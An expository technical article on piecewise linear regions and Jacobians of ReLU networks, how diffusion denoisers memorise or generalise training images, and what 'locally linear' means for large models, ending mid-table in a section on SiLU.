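# Local linear maps in trained neural networks, and where generative models memorise and generalise

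## Denoisers, Jacobians and what counts as memorising

A ReLU network is a neural network whose function is made of many linear maps joined together, each applying in a different region of the input space. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, behave approximately like this. Most of the pictures they generate are new, but a few are near-copies of training images. One possible explanation is that some of the linear maps store training images while others capture general structure. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single network can both store images and capture general structure. Judging this explanation requires some linear algebra and a definition of copying, which is harder to supply.

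### Layers and their derivatives

The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as the 1,024 pixel values of a 32 by 32 greyscale image. A layer multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple fixed function to each result. The multiplication is a linear map: doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. For example, taking $(a, b)$ to $(a+b,\ 3b)$ is linear, but squaring $a$ is not. Without the fixed function, a stack of layers could be replaced by one matrix and one set of added constants. A common choice of fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

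Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b).$$

At the input $(3,1)$ both units are on, the two $b$'s cancel, and the function is $a$. At $(1,3)$ the first unit is off and the function is $b$. For positive $b$ the network returns the larger of its two inputs, which no single linear map can do.

The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at one input. For the toy network it is $(1\ \ 0)$ at the first point and $(0\ \ 1)$ at the second. For a network that turns one 32-by-32 image into another, it has about a million entries, each describing how one output pixel responds to a small change in one input pixel. The toy network is bias-free, meaning it has no additive constants. In a bias-free ReLU network, the output equals the Jacobian times the input; for example, $(1\ \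 0)$ times $(3,1)$ is 3. In a network with constants, the Jacobian still describes how the output changes near an input, but multiplying it by the input no longer gives the output.

A matrix with a million entries is hard to read, so people look at its singular values. A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. For example, the map from $(a,b)$ to $(3a,\ 0.1b)$ has singular values 3 and 0.1. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The map from $(a,b)$ to $(a+b,\ 2a+2b)$ has rank 1 because all its outputs lie on one line. In trained networks, singular values are rarely exactly zero, so "low rank" means that a few are large and the rest are small.

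### Generating images by removing noise

A denoiser is a network that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. To train it, one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$, giving $y = x + \sigma z$, and adjusts the network $f$ to reduce the average squared error $\|f(y) - x\|^2$ over many images and noise levels. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) write in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that diffusion models are "nothing more than image denoisers". A diffusion model generates an image by applying its denoiser repeatedly.

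Generation starts from pure noise. In the version that Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, use, the noise level starts at 80 and falls to 0.002, and the image follows the equation

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = -\frac{f(x) - x}{\sigma}.$$

A computer solves this in steps. A step from noise level 10 to noise level 9 moves the image a tenth of the way towards the denoiser's current estimate. The denoiser then runs again on the result, at noise level 9, and produces a slightly different estimate.

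There is a second description of the same procedure, in terms of probability. Write $p_\sigma(y)$ for the probability density of noisy images at noise level $\sigma$. The gradient of its logarithm is the score, which points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. If $f^\star$ is the denoiser with the lowest possible average squared error, then

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{f^\star(y) - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

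*Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) credits the relation to Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961; it is also called Tweedie's formula. Rearranged, it gives the denoised image as the noisy image plus $\sigma^2$ times the score, which is a single step uphill on the log density. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) stresses that this is the density of noisy images, not of clean ones. Suppose, for example, that each clean image is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy values then have variance $1+\sigma^2$ and score $-y/(1+\sigma^2)$, so the best denoiser is $y/(1+\sigma^2)$, which halves its input when $\sigma = 1$.

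Differentiating once more gives the Jacobian of the best denoiser:

$$\nabla f^\star(y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]}{\sigma^2},$$

the covariance of the clean images that might lie behind $y$, divided by the noise variance. Along directions in which those candidates still differ a lot, the denoiser lets variation in its input through. Along directions in which they all agree, it flattens the input. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this shrinkage: for a bias-free ReLU denoiser with a symmetric, non-negative Jacobian,

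$$f(y) = s_1\,(u_1 \cdot y)\,u_1 + s_2\,(u_2 \cdot y)\,u_2 + \dots,$$

where $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in image space and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the Jacobian at $y$; both change with the input. A singular value near 1 keeps the part of the image along its direction, and one near 0 deletes it. The symmetry assumption holds exactly for the best denoiser and only roughly for trained networks.

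### Two ideal denoisers

"Best" has been ambiguous so far. Under squared error, the best response to a noisy image is the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. This average depends on which clean images count as candidates.

One answer is everything in the distribution $p$ from which the training images came. That gives the population denoiser,

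$$f_{\mathrm{pop}}(y) = \frac{\int x\, p(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\|y-x\|^2/2\sigma^2\right) dx}{\int p(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\|y-x\|^2/2\sigma^2\right) dx}.$$

The training loss, however, involves only the $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the training set. As far as that loss goes there are no other candidates, and the integrals become sums. The result is the empirical denoiser:

$$f_{\mathrm{emp}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(y)\, x_i, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

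The denoiser that exactly minimises the training loss outputs a weighted average of the training images. The weights depend only on the noise level and each image's distance from the noisy input, so the average can be computed without training a network.

The empirical denoiser returns the mean of the whole training set at very high noise and the nearest training image at very low noise. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) derives these results as a pair of limits. For example, suppose the training set has two images, and a noisy image is at distance 2 from the first and 3 from the second. Their weights are 51% and 49% at $\sigma = 10$, and 92% and 8% at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the first image has more than 99.99% of the weight.

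Perfect training would therefore only reproduce the training set. Sampling starts with estimates close to the overall mean. As the noise level falls, one training image gets nearly all the weight, and every later step moves the sample towards that image until the two match. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the end of the process as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval. With a single candidate left there is almost no variance, so the covariance formula gives a Jacobian close to zero for the empirical denoiser.

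A diffusion model that reaches the global minimum of its training loss produces copies of its training examples, so a useful model has to stop short of that minimum. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that diffusion models therefore differ from image classifiers, which can fit every training label and still do well on new images.

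Given enough data, trained networks stop short of memorising their training set. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a standard diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With 50,000 training images, they found no copies among 10,000 generated images. With 1,000 training images and a much longer training run, over 90% of the generated images were copies. But an absence of copies does not show that a network is close to the population denoiser, and for photographs nobody can write down that denoiser to compare.

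Kadkhodaie and colleagues got around this by training pairs of networks on sets of face photographs with no image in common, then starting both networks of a pair from the same noise. If each network approximates the population denoiser, the two should produce similar images, since there is only one population. With up to 100 training images each, both networks returned pictures from their own sets. With 1,000, the outputs resembled a training image, distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled any image in either set. This is good evidence that the result had stopped depending on the particular training images, but weaker evidence that the shared result is correct, because two networks of the same design could share an error.

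### When is an image a copy?

Memorisation here means generating a near-copy of a training example, as judged by a stated similarity test. Generalisation means generating samples that fit the data distribution and are not copies. Marion and Wu call these two requirements fidelity and novelty, and point out that a model generating pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity.

The obvious test is an absolute one, which counts a generated image as a copy if its distance to some training image falls below a threshold. Nasr and colleagues define extraction this way, with distances scaled to run from 0 to 1. One near-identical portrait from the image generator Stable Diffusion lay 0.031 from its original. An entirely recognisable generated picture of Barack Obama lay more than 0.3 from every training image, so it did not count. Raw pixel distance gave false matches between plain images with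 shared grey backgrounds, so Nasr and colleagues cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair.

Most of the work on small diffusion models uses a relative test instead, which Gu and colleagues credit to Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*. Let $d_1$ be the distance from a generated image to the nearest training image and $d_2$ the distance to the second nearest. The image counts as a copy if

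$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} < \frac{1}{3}.$$

One test counts a generated image as a copy when its distance to the nearest training image is less than one-third of its distance to the second nearest. An image at distances of 4 and 15 is therefore a copy, while one at 4 and 10 is not. A model's memorisation rate is the share of its samples that count as copies. The one-third threshold is empirical, chosen because it matches what people recognise as copying, and it is still in use in late 2026, for example in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026). *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares squared distances and leaves the threshold open; one-third on distances corresponds to one-ninth on squares. Marion and Wu use features from a network built for copy detection instead of pixels, and count an image as a copy when its similarity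 to a training image exceeds 0.6. Memorisation rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

The ratio test can miss a copy when the training set contains the same picture twice. A perfect copy of that picture is equally close to both, so the ratio is near 1 and the test does not flag the copy. This is particularly unfortunate because models are most likely to reproduce duplicated pictures, by orders of magnitude according to Nasr and colleagues. The remedy is to remove duplicates first, as *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) does for the photograph collection ImageNet.

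Pixel distance misses other copies because it is a poor measure of resemblance. Shifting a training image by a few pixels is enough to hide the match, as van den Burg and Williams (2021) note in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*. Pixel distance also misses copies of part of an image, and switching to learned features doesn't fix this. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes generated images that reuse a fixed template while the rest of the picture varies, and the varying part dominates any whole-image score. *SolidMark* (2025) shows the opposite error, in which nearly single-coloured images are counted as copies even under a distance that takes other near neighbours into account.

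Finding no copies among 10,000 sampled images is compatible with a true copying rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that produces a hundred million images would produce about 30,000 copies. The rate also doesn't measure how many different training images are copied, so a model that repeatedly copies one image can have the same rate as a model that copies thousands.

Training images can also influence a model's outputs without being copied. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 small grey face images and compared their outputs from identical noise. The outputs grew more alike early in training, then began to diverge as each network's outputs moved closer to its own training images, while the error on unseen images was still falling. The fraction of outputs that the ratio test counted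 as memorised stayed below one in a thousand throughout. I would not call the later outputs memorised under the definition above, but they still depend on the training set.

Quality scores do not show whether a model has memorised its training images. The usual score, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of an image classifier. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) warns that reproducing the reference images can improve FID.

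Van den Burg and Williams define memorisation without neighbours at all. Their score for a training image $x_i$ in a training set $D$ is

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D \text{ without } x_i),$$

where $P$ is the probability density that the model assigns to the image, averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 10 means that including the image in the training set makes it about 22,000 times more probable. The price is a great deal of retraining, even though in practice they leave out images in batches, and their experiments used variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator.

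The same paper contains an early version of the regional idea, that memorisation and generalisation can occur at once in different regions of the input space, with memorisation where there are too few observations to generalise from. Two years later, Yoon and colleagues called the two mutually exclusive. This is true of a single generated image almost by definition, since a copy is not new. It need not be true of a whole network, because a network with a memorisation rate of 5% copies from some starting points and not from others.

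## How a ReLU network splits its inputs into regions with one linear map each

In a ReLU network, a region of the input space is a set of inputs that switch on the same units. Within each region, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. This follows from how ReLU works, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

### Fixing which units are on

Consider a network with two hidden layers, with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, and a final layer ($W_3$, $b_3$) without ReLU. Run the network on some input and write down which units are on and which are off. This list is the input's activation pattern. A unit that is on passes its value along unchanged, which amounts to multiplying by 1, and a unit that is off multiplies by 0. So for every input with this pattern, a layer of ReLUs does the same thing as a diagonal matrix $D$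 of ones and zeros:

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3.$$

Nothing in this expression is nonlinear any more. Multiplying out gives $f(x) = Ax + b$, with

$$A = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1, \qquad b = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3.$$

In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) use induction to prove the same thing for any number of layers. The derivative of $Ax + b$ is $A$, so $A$ is also the Jacobian at every input in the region.

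Each region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that may stretch to infinity, because a finite list of linear inequalities defines it. A first-layer unit is on when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is a linear inequality in $x$. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the values that reach the second layer are linear functions of $x$ plus constants, so the second layer's conditions are also linear inequalities in $x$. The same holds for each later layer. Since the region is convex, if two inputs have the same pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them.

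Here is a case with two inputs and two units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2.$$

The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ cut the plane into four wedges that meet at the origin.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Wedge | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | $3x_1 - x_2$ |
| on | off | top | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| off | on | bottom | $2x_1 - 2x_2$ |
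| off | off | left | $0$ |

At the input $(2,1)$, the units output 3 and 1, so $y = 3 + 2 = 5$. The map for the right wedge also gives $6 - 1 = 5$. At $(1,2)$, the input to $h_2$ is $-1$, so that unit is off and $y = 3$. The map for the top wedge also gives $1 + 2 = 3$.

Two units can produce fewer than four regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example whose units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, because $x_1 + x_2$ would have to be both above 0 and below $-1$. This leaves three regions, separated by parallel lines.

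Different patterns can also share a map. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has two patterns but equals $x$ everywhere, so it has a single linear region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that the literature often conflates the regions of individual patterns with linear regions. A linear region can be non-convex, since it may consist of several patterns' regions joined together. For almost all choices of weights, though, most patterns have their own map, so the number of patterns is close to the number of linear regions.

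### With and without constants

The formula for $b$ shows why the output of a bias-free ReLU network equals its Jacobian times its input. Each term in it contains $b_1$, $b_2$ or $b_3$, so if those are zero, $b$ is zero in every region and

$$f(x) = J(x)\,x.$$

The only exceptions are inputs exactly on a boundary, where the Jacobian does not exist.

Adding a constant to one unit of the worked example, so that $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$, raises the output at $(2,1)$ from 5 to 6. The Jacobian is still $(3\ \ {-1})$, so multiplying it by the input still gives 5, and the missing 1 is the region's $b$. Where $h_1$ is off, $b$ is 0, so no single correction works for the whole network.

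In a bias-free ReLU network, doubling the input doubles what every unit receives, so no unit switches on or off and the output doubles. The same holds for any positive factor $c$, so each region is a cone: if it contains an image, it contains every brighter and darker copy of that image. Differentiating $f(cx) = c f(x)$ with respect to $c$, at $c = 1$, gives $J(x)\,x = f(x)$ again, and this identity holds for any differentiable function that scales this way. For example, the length $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ has Jacobian $(0.6\ \ 0.8)$ at $(3,4)$, and multiplying by the input gives 5, the correct length, but the function isn't linear on any region. Finding that $f(x) = J(x)\,x$ in a network is therefore no evidence that the network is piecewise linear.

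### Affine splines

With one input, a continuous piecewise linear function is a chain of straight segments. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, treat a ReLU network as the many-dimensional version, which they call an affine spline, and write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_{\omega} (A_\omega x + c_\omega)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in \omega].$$

The sum runs over all regions $\omega$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x \in \omega]$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, so for any input the sum reduces to the term for the region containing that input.

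Each first-layer unit contributes one flat boundary to the input space. A second-layer unit's boundary is flat in the space of first-layer outputs, but in the input space it bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. For example, if the worked example's output $y$ feeds into one more unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 2)$, the new unit's boundary is the set where $y = 2$. This is the line $3x_1 - x_2 = 2$ in the right wedge, $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ in the top wedge, and $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ in the bottom wedge. The three pieces join into one bent line with corners at $(1,1)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$. It cuts three of the four wedges in two, so there are now seven regions.

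One could fit a spline directly, without a network, by choosing the boundaries freely and then a map for each piece. Balestriero and colleagues point out that this is combinatorially hard even with one input variable, and that nobody has a clear way to extend it to two. In a network, the same weights determine both the boundaries and the maps, and gradient descent can adjust those weights.

Setting the constants to zero restricts where the region boundaries can go. Balestriero and colleagues set up an 11-layer network for star-shaped data in the plane. With all constants at zero, every boundary passed through the origin and the regions could not line up with the data. Random constants spread the regions over the whole plane, including places with no data.

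For large inputs, one can at least examine two-dimensional slices. SplineCam, a program by the same group, computes the exact regions that intersect a chosen plane. The group applied it to a five-layer network that distinguishes two kinds of cat in 64-by-64 photographs. On the plane through three training images, they found a very large number of regions in a small patch.

The local maps have had at least one practical use in image generation. Older generators turn a fairly short list of random numbers into an image in one pass, and those built from ReLU-like units apply one affine map per region. In region $\omega$, the map with matrix $A_\omega$ stretches volume by the factor $\sqrt{\det(A_\omega^\top A_\omega)}$. Generated images are sparser where this factor is large, so drawing inputs in proportion to it evens out the coverage. Balestriero and colleagues report that, without retraining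 the model, this produced 41% more male faces from StyleGAN2, a face generator whose training photographs were disproportionately of women.

### How many regions there are

A network with $N$ units has $2^N$ conceivable activation patterns, so it has at most $2^N$ linear regions. For one hidden layer of $n$ units and $d$ inputs, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the exact maximum as

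$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j},$$

which is 529 for 32 units and two inputs.

Depth raises the maximum number of regions because layers can fold the input space. The function $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ folds the number line at zero. Later layers receive the same value for $x$ and $-x$, so whatever they compute on the positive side also appears on the negative side. A second fold gives $\big||x| - 1\big|$, which has four linear pieces. Ten folds with suitable shifts give 1,024 pieces from 20 units, whereas a single layer of 20 units gives at most 21. But all 1,024 pieces have a slope of 1 or $-1$, so a network can have many regions without having many different linear maps.

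Montúfar and colleagues use folding to show that some choice of weights gives a network with $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$ (none smaller than $d$) at least

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions. For three layers of 32 units and two inputs, this comes to 34,668,544.

Networks in practice have far fewer regions than that. Hanin and Rolnick argue that with random weights the average number of regions is about $N^d/d!$, whatever the depth. For the same 96 units and two inputs that is 4,608, roughly a 7,500th of the number above. They prove only an upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume, with an unspecified constant factor and conditions on the gradients and constants. The evidence that the estimate holds after training is experimental. When they trained this network to memorise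 arbitrary yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane, a task that should benefit from extra regions, the count grew only by a small factor.

Their explanation is easiest to follow along a straight line through the input space. A boundary appears wherever the value entering a unit crosses that unit's threshold. For one unit to produce many boundaries, the value has to cross the threshold many times, which requires steep or carefully coordinated slopes. Random weights rarely produce such slopes, and gradient descent doesn't seem to find weights that do. A typical line therefore passes through about as many regions as the network has units.

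Wei and colleagues have since counted regions exactly in small trained networks. Their program, AffineLens, starts from a box in which every input lies between $-1$ and 1. At each layer, it solves linear programs to find which boundaries cut each existing region, then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it finds no new ones. In a network with four inputs and four layers of 32 units, it found 2,294,901 regions. For this network, the estimate $N^d/d!$ gives about 11 million regions over the whole input space, and the folding construction gives almost $3 \times 10^{15}$.

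Their tables can also be used to compare networks with 64 units arranged in different ways, which they do not do. The "achievable" columns come from the formulas of Montúfar and colleagues and cover the whole input space, while the counts cover only the box.

| Hidden layers | Counted, 3 inputs | Achievable, 3 inputs | Counted, 4 inputs | Achievable, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 64 | 15,800 | 43,745 | 188,312 | 679,121 |
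| two of 32 | 12,442 | 5,489,000 | 256,653 | 169,775,104 |
| four of 16 | 10,524 | 1,361,328,125 | 163,502 | 42,228,252,672 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that depth greatly increases the number of regions, but their deeper networks also had more units. With the number of units held at 64, depth makes little difference to the counts, as Hanin and Rolnick predicted. There is only one count per arrangement, so I wouldn't read anything into the smaller differences. Four skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, raised the number of regions from 7,026 to 21,263 after the same training.

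The regions are few only in relative terms. For 1,024 inputs (a 32-by-32 image) and 10,000 units, the estimate $N^d/d!$ has more than 1,400 digits. That is too many regions to list, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly to large networks and high-dimensional inputs.

### Why the regions are not a lookup table

As Sattelberg and colleagues observe, all of a ReLU network's linear maps come from the same weight matrices with different rows removed. The network therefore doesn't work like a table with an independent matrix for each region, which could keep training images in some entries and general structure in others without the two interfering. In the network with 2,294,901 regions, each map needs five numbers per output (four slopes and a constant), so storing the maps separately would take over 11 million numbers, while the network has only about 3,400 weights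 and constants.

The maps of neighbouring regions are especially closely related. In the worked example, going from $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$ crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$ and switches off $h_2$, which changes the map from $3x_1 - x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2$. The difference, $2(x_1 - x_2)$, is exactly what $h_2$ contributed before it switched off. It is zero on the line, so the two pieces meet without a jump.

The same holds in any ReLU network. Suppose crossing a boundary switches one unit on or off. Let $v \cdot x + c$ be the unit's input, and let the vector $u$ describe how the unit's output affects the network's output. Then the two maps differ by $u\,(v \cdot x + c)$, which is zero on the boundary because the unit's input is zero there. The Jacobians differ by $u v^\top$, a matrix of rank 1. In a network that turns one 32-by-32 image into another, crossing one boundary can change all million or so entries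 of the Jacobian, but the 2,048 entries of $u$ and $v$ determine the entire change.

Jacobians in two regions with $k$ boundaries between them therefore differ by a matrix of rank at most $k$. If the Jacobian has rank 100 at one image and rank 5 at another, the straight line between the images must cross at least 95 boundaries. Ranks in trained networks are rarely this clear-cut, so the number is a guide at best. The rank bound limits how many directions can change at each crossing, but a single unit with large weights can still alter the map drastically. Even so, a network that memorises in one place and generalises in another must change from one kind of map to the other across the regions in between, using weights that both places share. Balestriero and colleagues make the more general point that a network can represent far fewer functions than a collection of independent pieces could,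 because its pieces must join continuously.

### The Polytope Lens

If regions describe a ReLU network completely, they may also be the right units for explaining what it has learned. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed studying regions in addition to directions, the usual focus, which are combinations of unit activations that stand for one concept, such as fur or a car wheel. Making an activation vector longer would only strengthen the concept in a purely linear network, but in a ReLU network it also switches later units on and off, which can change the meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's response to a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah".

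Their basic unit is a group of neighbouring regions with similar maps. They label each region with its activation pattern, which they call a spline code, and measure how far apart two regions are by counting the units on which their codes differ. The regions can divide a hidden layer's activations as well as the original input, since the layers after it are also a ReLU network.

They tested the idea on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2 small, a language model, with mixed results. Clustering activations by spline code gave groups that mostly had one meaning each, even though the codes record only which units are on. But directions found by a standard matrix factorisation also mostly had one meaning, so the result doesn't favour regions over directions. In the image classifier, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference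 was small, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. They also expected answers to change where lengthening an activation vector crossed many boundaries. Instead, boundaries were densest when they shrank the vector, and many answers changed at large lengths where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues acknowledged several drawbacks. There are exponentially many regions, a direction keeps its meaning only locally, and they had no way to break the description into parts that can be understood separately. Asked whether the gains justify these drawbacks, they answered that they were "not sure". A commenter on the online version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* added that any ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so the mathematics alone cannot show that polytopes are a natural way to interpret a trained network.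 Sharkey replied to a reader that regions and directions can both be meaningful, and that if every boundary passes through the origin, regions essentially are directions. This is the case in a bias-free network, where an input's region depends on its direction and not its length.

The more basic difficulty is that the regions are so many and so small that a single one explains very little. Sattelberg and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that even in simple networks, fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image.

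Groups of regions look more promising. Sattelberg and colleagues collected the local maps at the training images, clustered them, and replaced the map at each test image with the nearest cluster's average. The unmodified Inception-v3, a much larger classifier, labelled 9,908 of 10,000 test images correctly. With ten average maps for each of its ten outputs, it got 9,660 right, and with one per output it got 974, no better than guessing. ResNet-152 lost more, falling from 9,892 to 8,166 with ten maps per output. These numbers somewhat overstate how well the clusters work, because the procedure runs the full network to get an image's own map and then uses that map to pick the cluster. Even so, the maps in a great many regions are evidently nearly interchangeable. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier analysis which similarly found that many neighbouring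 regions in trained networks have similar maps, so counting regions overstates how nonlinear the network is.

### Components that are not piecewise linear

The derivation also covers several common components. Convolution is a matrix multiplication with repeated weights, and average pooling and skip connections are linear. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, is piecewise linear, so the activation pattern must also record which value was largest.

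Smooth activation functions do not fit. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises gradually with the input:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

SiLU has no switches or region boundaries, so the Jacobian changes gradually with the input. At $x = 2$, SiLU multiplies the input by 0.88 to give 1.76, but its slope is 1.09. Slope times input gives 2.18, so the bias-free identity fails even with no constants. The multiplier that reproduces the output and the slope that describes small changes are the same number for ReLU but differ for SiLU, which makes "the local linear map" ambiguous. The ambiguity fades far from zero, where the multiplier settles near 0 or 1. Balestriero and colleagues mention an extension of the spline theory to such functions that replaces on and off with probabilities.

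Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size. Whether they keep the network piecewise linear depends on how they compute the scale. After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages, so it is an affine step, although the constants it adds generally break the bias-free identity. Layer normalisation and group normalisation compute the scale from the current input. A simplified version divides a vector by its length, taking both $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Scaling the input doesn't change the output, so the Jacobian times the input is zero, whereas the bias-free identity requires it to equal the output.

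Attention layers in transformers are not linear, even in a small neighbourhood of an input. The output at each position is a weighted average of values from many positions, and both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the output involves products of varying quantities. Linear rewrites of transformers make these layers linear by holding the weights fixed at those computed for the current input. Black and colleagues left attention as an open problem. Balestriero and colleagues' theory applies to ReLU blocks inside transformers but does not fully cover them as a whole.

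Large diffusion models usually contain smooth activations, input-dependent normalisation and attention, so they have no exact linear regions. They still have a Jacobian at every input, and it may change very little over distances that matter for denoising.

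## What it means to call a large network locally linear

"Locally linear" has at least four meanings in work on large models, so two papers can both use the phrase and still give conflicting accounts of what a network does a short distance from a given input.

| Name | Statement | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| exact region | $f(x') = Ax' + b$ | at every input $x'$ in the region, with no error |
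| tangent | $f(x+h) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,h$ | for steps $h$ up to a stated length, with a stated error |
| frozen map | $f(x) = A(x)\,x$ | at $x$ only |
| averaged Jacobian | $\bar{J} = \mathbb{E}[J(x)]$ | at no particular input |

None of these names is standard. In a bias-free ReLU network, the region's matrix, the Jacobian and the frozen map are the same matrix, so one name can cover all three. Networks with smooth activations, normalisation and attention have no exact linear regions, and their Jacobian differs from the frozen map.

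### How far the tangent reaches

The tangent approximation replaces a function near $x$ with its value at $x$ plus the Jacobian times the step. For any differentiable function, the error shrinks faster than the step does:

$$\frac{\|f(x+h) - f(x) - J(x)\,h\|}{\|h\|} \to 0 \quad \text{as} \quad \|h\| \to 0.$$

This is the definition of differentiability, so every network made of smooth parts is locally linear in this sense, even one with random weights. The function $\sin x$ is within about 1% of $x$ up to $x = 0.24$, while $\sin(1000x)$ is equally close to $1000x$ only up to $x = 0.00024$. Both are locally linear at zero and differ only in how far from zero the linear approximation stays accurate.

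A useful claim of local linearity therefore states the distance over which the linear approximation holds and the size of its error. For a denoiser, the natural unit of distance is the size of the noise. In a 32-by-32 image, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a typical length of $32\sigma$, so a linear approximation that failed beyond a length of $0.1\sigma$ would be of little use for understanding denoising. The direction of the step also matters, since a function can be nearly straight along one direction and strongly curved along another.

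In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) claim that the blocks of a language model are well approximated by their tangents. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to a vector of activations. They compute each block's Jacobian at the average activation over a set of prompts, and use it to approximate the block at other activations. They report small errors across several model families and sizes, and strong correlations between a block's Jacobians at different activations. The approximation has to hold across the spread of activations that real prompts produce, which is much more demanding than holding in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood.

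Some of that similarity comes from the architecture, since each block adds its output to its input and all of its Jacobians therefore include the same identity matrix. The finding also covers only one block at a time, and only the activation at the last position in the text. Small differences can build up over a whole network. If each of 40 blocks stretched some direction 2% more for one prompt than for another, the full stack would stretch it about 2.2 times as much.

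### Two slopes for one function

The difference between a tangent and a frozen map already appears in SiLU (also called Swish), the smooth activation function from the previous section. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by the gate $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The frozen map holds the gate at 0.881 and lets only the $x$ that multiplies it vary, which gives the line $0.881x$. The tangent uses the function's slope at 2, 1.091, which gives the line $1.762 + 1.091(x-2)$.

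| Input | Swish | Tangent at 2 | Frozen at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.420 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
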